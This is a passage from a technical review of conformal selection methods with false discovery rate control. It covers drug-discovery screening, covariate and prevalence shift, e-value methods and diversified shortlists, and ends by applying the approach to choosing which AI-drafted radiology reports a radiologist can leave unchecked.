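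The comparison used 15 data sets that Merck released for a 2012 competition, with 1,569 to 37,388 compounds each. The task was to pick compounds with *low* activity, as a company would to avoid side effects. Bai's team ran 100 random splits at error levels from 10% to 50%, first on a tenth of each data set and then on all of it.

Conformal selection kept the error rate at or below the chosen level on all the full data sets, and generally did so on the small subsets, the smallest of which had about 55 calibration compounds. eCounterscreen often exceeded the level on small data sets and at strict levels. Conformal selection's power was at least comparable to eCounterscreen's, and clearly higher on some data sets. It was also faster, taking 39 seconds on the largest data set, compared with 71 seconds for one version of eCounterscreen and about 22 hours for another.

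The random splits made the calibration compounds and candidates exchangeable. Merck had divided its data by time, but Bai and colleagues used only the earlier part, so the results don't show how well the method would work on compounds made later. They warn against running the method separately for several targets and keeping only the compounds selected for every target, because the final list's FDR may be too high even if each separate list's FDR is acceptable.

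A single cutoff can also give nearly identical compounds opposite decisions. In *Beyond Go/No-Go Decisions*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of compounds with predictions of 9.9 and 10.1 micromolar in a safety test with a cutoff of 10. They add an "indeterminate" group for borderline compounds, which is useful if the company has a cheaper follow-up test for them. One version of their method limits the share of truly borderline compounds among those labelled "pass" or "fail". This limit doesn't cover clear failures labelled "pass", which may be the more serious mistake.

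### Choosing the error level afterwards

As in outlier detection, the FDR guarantee holds only if the company chooses q before it sees the results. But a laboratory often has a fixed number of places to fill, so it may want to raise q until it has selected enough candidates.

The bound from Song and colleagues is one solution. Zhu and Simeone (2026) propose another in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*. They replace p-values with e-values, for which larger numbers are stronger evidence. They also reverse the direction of the scores, so promising candidates have high scores. A candidate's e-value is its score divided by the average of that score and all the calibration scores. If the score used the true outcome, exchangeability would make this ratio average exactly 1. For a bad candidate, using c instead of the true outcome cannot raise the ratio, so large e-values are rare among bad candidates.

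The method ranks the candidates by e-value and attaches an estimated FDP to the top k, for every k:

estimated FDP = m / (k × smallest e-value in the list), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose there are 100 candidates. If the tenth-highest e-value is 50, the estimate for the top ten is 100/(10 × 50), or 20%. If the twentieth-highest is 20, the estimate for the top twenty is 25%. The company can look at all of these lists and then choose the one that suits its budget.

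Zhu and Simeone prove that the actual FDP divided by the estimate averages at most 1, however the company chooses. If the estimate were always q, this would be ordinary FDR control at level q. When the estimate varies, its average is approximately an upper limit on the FDR. A particular list can still have a higher FDP than its estimate, as some did in the experiments. Song and colleagues' bound protects better against this, but it is usually looser.

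Zhu and Simeone tested the method on the 215 job applicants and on sensor readings from the Shuttle data set. Choosing the BH level after seeing the results and reporting it as the error rate gave an average ratio above 1, so the reported rates were too optimistic. Another approach used half of the calibration data to choose the level and the other half to make the selection. It was reliable, but on Shuttle it often failed to select the required 10% of cases. The e-value method selected enough cases every time, and its average ratio was the closest to 1.

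This flexibility can reduce accuracy. On a data set of musk molecules, the e-value method always filled the list, but with a higher share of errors than ordinary conformal selection at a comparable level. The method also has a setting that controls how strongly the score favours the highest predictions. Zhu and Simeone set it to 3 for simulated data and 50 for real data. The guarantee holds if a company chooses among the lists from one setting, but not if it tries several settings and keeps the most attractive result.

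## What if new candidates differ from past ones, or the shortlist must be varied?

The guarantee of conformal selection does not apply when past cases differ systematically from new candidates, because the two groups are then not exchangeable. Such differences can arise from how the past cases were chosen. Chemists favour certain structures when they pick compounds to test, and those compounds become the calibration data for the next search. Colleges know graduation outcomes only for students they admitted, and employers know job performance only for people they hired.

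In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) correct for one kind of difference, covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between features and outcome stays the same. Chemists who choose compounds by their recorded structure create a covariate shift. A recruiter who relies on unrecorded interviews may create a different problem, because the people hired may be better than other applicants with identical files.

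### Weighting the calibration cases

The correction gives each case a weight, which is how common its features are among new candidates divided by how common they are among past cases. Ignoring ties, the weighted p-value of a candidate is

p = (total weight of calibration cases with lower scores + candidate's weight) / (total weight of all calibration cases + candidate's weight).

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

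Suppose chemical family A makes up 80% of past tests but only 40% of the new library, and family B makes up the rest. Each A compound gets a weight of 40/80, or 0.5, and each B compound gets 60/20, or 3. A calibration set of 15 A compounds and 4 B compounds has a total weight of 19.5. If only one calibration compound scores lower than a new B candidate, and that compound is also from family B, the candidate's p-value is (3 + 3)/(19.5 + 3), or 0.27. Without weights, it is 2/20, or 0.10. Even a B candidate that scores lower than the whole calibration set gets 3/22.5, or 0.13, because four past compounds are little evidence about family B.

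These p-values are valid because the weights reflect how likely each compound is to be the new one. If one new compound were mixed with the 19 calibration compounds and all were exchangeable, each of the twenty would be equally likely to be the new one. Here each B compound is six times as likely as each A compound, in proportion to their weights. The p-value is the share of the total weight at or below the new score, so it is at most 0.1 with probability at most 0.1. As before, the threshold stands in for the candidate's unseen outcome.

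### A separate cutoff for each candidate

Weighting can break PRDS, the form of positive dependence that the usual proof for BH relies on. Without weights, a small p-value for one candidate suggests that the calibration scores are high, which makes the other p-values small too. With weights, a p-value may instead be small because of which weights happen to be in the calibration set, and the other p-values may then be larger. Jin and Candès constructed an example in which PRDS fails, and found that failure is likely when low scores tend to come with high weights.

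Their method, weighted conformalized selection, gives each candidate its own cutoff:

1. Treat the candidate as an extra calibration case, and compute "auxiliary" p-values for all the other candidates.
2. Set the candidate's own p-value to zero and run BH on the batch. If the resulting list has k cases, the candidate's cutoff is qk/m.
3. Keep the candidate for now if its original weighted p-value is within that cutoff.
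4. After doing this for every candidate, remove some of those kept, usually with the help of a random number. This step is necessary because the final list may be shorter than the k that set a candidate's cutoff.

The auxiliary p-values depend on which compounds are in the enlarged calibration set, but not on which of them is the new candidate. Given that set, the candidate's cutoff is therefore independent of its rank. The proof uses this independence in place of PRDS, and the FDR is at most q for any model if the weights are correct and the cases are independent.

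The extra steps may change little in practice. Jin and Candès proved that BH with weighted p-values controls the FDR in large samples if the weights are bounded, and it controlled the FDR in all their experiments. On records of a bank's marketing calls, BH and the method with the extra steps disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 cases. The version of the last step that uses no random number can be far too strict. In simulated treatment data with 250 calibration cases and 100 test points, it never selected anyone.

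### What happens when the weights are wrong

Jin and Candès tested the method on the 30,060 drug–target pairs from their earlier work, training a neural network on 20% of them. They created a shift by making pairs with high predicted binding more likely to enter the calibration set, and drew 5,000 test pairs from the remaining pairs. A pair counted as good if its binding strength was above the 80th percentile for its target. Over 200 runs, the FDR stayed within its limit at q = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The clipped score's FDR came close to the limit, while the simple score had a much lower FDR and much less power.

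Jin and Candès knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves, but a company would have to estimate them. If no estimated weight is wrong by more than a factor of γ in either direction, the FDR in a large batch is at most about qγ². At q = 0.1, errors of up to a factor of 1.5 raise this limit from 10% to 22.5%, and errors of up to a factor of two raise it to 40%. The actual FDR may be much lower. But γ depends on the largest error for any kind of case, so one poorly estimated group can make the limit useless.

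Weights cannot correct for every difference between past and new candidates. They fail if the relation between features and outcome has changed, as when a laboratory changes its test so that the same compound gives a different reading. They also fail if there are no similar past cases to weight, as when a college has never admitted a certain kind of student. Within these limits, the same weights also work for outlier testing, for example when a bank has deliberately balanced its reference payments between men and women but the new payments are unbalanced.

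### Using a model's internal representations

Weights are especially hard to estimate for molecules and proteins, which can differ in thousands of ways. Where past cases are sparse, a few of them can get very large weights and dominate every p-value. *TxConformal*, by Jin, Huang and colleagues including Candès, replaces the raw features with a neural network's hidden representation, the numbers the network computes for a case on the way to its prediction. The method balances these numbers between past cases and new candidates, then computes p-values. These can be used in BH or to estimate the errors in a list that someone has already chosen.

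In a talk, Jin describes several realistic shifts for this approach. In one, the past data come from four rounds of protein experiments and the new candidates are proteins with a single mutation. In another, the past data are earlier clinical trials and the task is to predict the outcomes of later ones.

TxConformal controlled the false discovery rate (FDR) in six tasks from different stages of drug discovery. In the search for promising combinations of genetic changes, it selected almost half as many false positives as the baseline methods, which could save tens of thousands of dollars in experiments. In the search for stable proteins, with a target FDR of 10%, it found about ten times as many as the baselines at strict stability thresholds, so ignoring a shift can make a list too short as well as unreliable.

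The most demanding test was a search for new antibiotics with a fixed budget. Jin and colleagues predicted the number of false positives before the laboratory results were known, and their prediction was close to the actual number. The approach still depends on the network's hidden representation. If that representation omits a property that affects the outcome, balancing it may not correct for differences in that property between past and new candidates.

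### A test on unfamiliar molecules

Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested ordinary conformal selection, without any correction, on molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds. A scaffold is a molecule's core, made up of its rings and the links between them. The data were 4,200 compounds with measured lipophilicity, which is how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water. A compound counted as a hit if its lipophilicity was at or above the 80th percentile of the training data.

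Srivastava and Kassetty trained a model on the more common scaffolds and used it to select from 832 compounds whose scaffolds each occurred only once in the data. They kept the model and these test compounds the same while comparing two calibration sets. One had 441 held-out compounds that shared scaffolds with the training data. The other had 428 compounds with new scaffolds, which made it exchangeable with the test compounds. The averages over 18 runs were:

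| Calibration scaffolds | q | FDR (95% interval) | Runs selecting nothing | Compounds selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 | 0.298 (0.180–0.448) | 28% | 16.1 |
| Familiar | 0.2 | 0.303 (0.243–0.355) | 6% | 44.8 |
| Familiar | 0.3 | 0.358 (0.335–0.380) | 0% | 91.8 |
| New | 0.1 | 0.139 (0.000–0.306) | 67% | 0.7 |
| New | 0.2 | 0.165 (0.082–0.252) | 33% | 15.9 |
| New | 0.3 | 0.302 (0.230–0.368) | 17% | 72.2 |

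With familiar scaffolds, the FDR exceeded its limit at every level, and at q = 0.1 it was about three times the limit. The model was more accurate on familiar molecules, so it gave few of the calibration misses a high prediction, which made the new molecules' p-values too small. With new scaffolds, the results were consistent with the guarantee at every level, but the method often selected nothing. The company would also have to measure 428 unfamiliar compounds before it could start.

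Conformal selection did not improve on the model's ranking. At q = 0.2 with new scaffolds, 66.1% of the selected compounds were hits, compared with 65.7% when Srivastava and Kassetty took the same number from the top of the ranking. This is expected because the clipped score keeps the model's ranking, and the method chooses how far down it to go. At q = 0.1 the hit rates were 53.8% for conformal selection and 76.9% for the top of the ranking, but they came from only about 13 compounds over all 18 runs, and random tie-breaking can reorder candidates in such short lists.

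The selection analysis was exploratory and used one data set with one fixed division of scaffolds. Srivastava and Kassetty didn't test weighted conformal selection, so their results show the harm from ignoring the shift but don't show whether weights would have corrected it.

### When good candidates become rarer

A laboratory's records may contain too many successes because researchers discarded failures that seemed uninteresting. Weights based on features can't correct this if the discarded compounds had the same features as the failed compounds that were kept. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) calculates how much this excess of successes can harm conformal selection with the clipped score.

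Suppose 20% of past compounds are inactive, but 80% of new ones are. Using all the calibration data at q = 0.1 is equivalent to calibrating on the inactive compounds alone at 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Since 80% of the new compounds are inactive, the FDR can approach 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, four times the intended level. Choi proved that this limit can't be improved in general. If inactive compounds were at least as common in the past as they are now, the FDR stays at or below the intended level.

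Calibrating on the inactive compounds alone avoids the problem if their scores have the same distribution in both groups, but it can greatly reduce power. With 199 inactive calibration compounds, 2,000 candidates and q = 0.1, BH selects either no candidates or at least 100. If only 50 candidates are active, at least half of any list will be inactive. To keep the FDR at or below 0.1, the method must then select nothing at least 80% of the time, however good the model is.

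Even a slight change in the scores of inactive compounds can push the FDR far above its target. Choi constructed an example with 999 inactive calibration compounds and 2,000 candidates, about 80% of them inactive. If 1.5% of the inactive candidates score better than every calibration compound, the FDR at q = 0.1 is at least 82%. This is a deliberately bad case, in which the model also ranks every active compound last. But it shows that two score distributions that look almost identical can give very different results at the top of the list, where selection takes place.

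One remedy is to test a random sample of the new library first and calibrate on that. This controls the FDR even if the old records are badly biased, but with a sample of 100 compounds, BH must select at least about 200 of 2,000 candidates or none. Adding old inactive compounds to the sample can help if their scores have the right distribution. If the company can't assume this, Choi's correction restores the FDR guarantee, but it never selects a compound that calibrating on the random sample alone would have missed.

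### Choosing a varied shortlist

A valid list can still be a poor use of a laboratory's budget if most of its compounds are nearly identical. Deleting some of the near-duplicates can break the FDR guarantee. Suppose a list has eight active compounds and two inactive ones, and six of the active compounds are near copies of one another. Keeping only one of the six leaves three active compounds and two inactive ones, which raises the share of errors from 20% to 40%.

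*Diversifying conformal selections* (Nair, Jin, Candès and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to prune the list without losing the guarantee. Like Zhu and Simeone's method for choosing the error level afterwards, it uses e-values, which are nonnegative measures of evidence. A candidate's e-value, counted as zero whenever the candidate is good, averages at most 1.

Nair and colleagues require every candidate on the final list to have an e-value of at least m/(q × length of the list). Each bad pick then adds at most q/m times its e-value to the FDP. That e-value averages at most 1, so the m candidates together add at most q to the FDR. This bound holds for any list that meets the condition, so the user can pick the most varied one.

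To compute the e-values, the method ranks calibration cases and candidates together and sets a cutoff. Every candidate within the cutoff gets the same e-value,

e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of calibration cases within the cutoff),

and the others get zero. Suppose there are 999 calibration cases, 100 candidates and q = 0.1. If a cutoff includes 30 candidates and 20 calibration cases, the e-value is 1,000/21, or about 48, and the user can keep any 21 or more of the 30. A stricter cutoff might include 20 candidates and 4 calibration cases. The e-value is then 200, and the user can keep any five or more of the 20. The stricter cutoff has fewer candidates but leaves more freedom to avoid duplicates.

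The user can't try every cutoff and keep the most attractive list, because that would favour cutoffs that look good by luck. The method therefore starts at the loose end of the ranking and moves towards the best scores. Each step reveals whether the next score belongs to a calibration case or a candidate, and the decision to stop can depend only on what has been revealed so far. Mathematicians call a point chosen this way a stopping time. Nair and colleagues proved that the e-values remain valid at any stopping time, and that BH's cutoff is one example.

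Their method starts at the BH cutoff and compares the variety available now with the variety expected from continuing. This calculation assumes the remaining calibration cases and candidates are in random order, which is only approximately true. If the assumption is wrong, the final list may be less varied than it could have been, but its FDR guarantee still holds.

In a test on job applicants, the method produced more diverse lists than ordinary conformal selection at the same nominal FDR, and diversity increased as the nominal FDR rose. An employer can define diversity by features that the prediction model doesn't use, such as gender. The calculation is exact and fast when diversity is measured by the share of the list that belongs to its least-represented group. Measures based on the similarity of every pair of compounds need approximations that could raise the FDR by a known factor, although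 Nair and colleagues saw no increase in their experiments.

### Selecting language-model outputs

The candidates can also be texts written by an AI system. In 2024 Yu Gui, Jin and Zhimei Ren applied conformal selection to such texts in a method called Conformal Alignment. Suppose a model drafts reports on chest X-rays. The unseen outcome is whether a draft agrees well enough with the report a radiologist would write. The calibration data are past X-rays with both a draft and a radiologist's report. A second model predicts the agreement for new drafts, and conformal selection then picks drafts to trust and leaves the rest for a radiologist to check.

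Reference reports take up experts' time, so splitting them between training the second model and calibration is wasteful. *Optimized Conformal Selection* (2024) develops selection methods for scores that depend on the data and includes tests on language-model outputs. Its data sets include MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and their reports.

A hospital that uses this approach also has to watch for the kinds of shifts that affect drug discovery. If it starts to see different patients, weighting the calibration cases may help. If it updates the model that writes the drafts, the old drafts no longer represent the new ones, so it should generate new drafts for the calibration X-rays and compare them with the radiologists' reports again.
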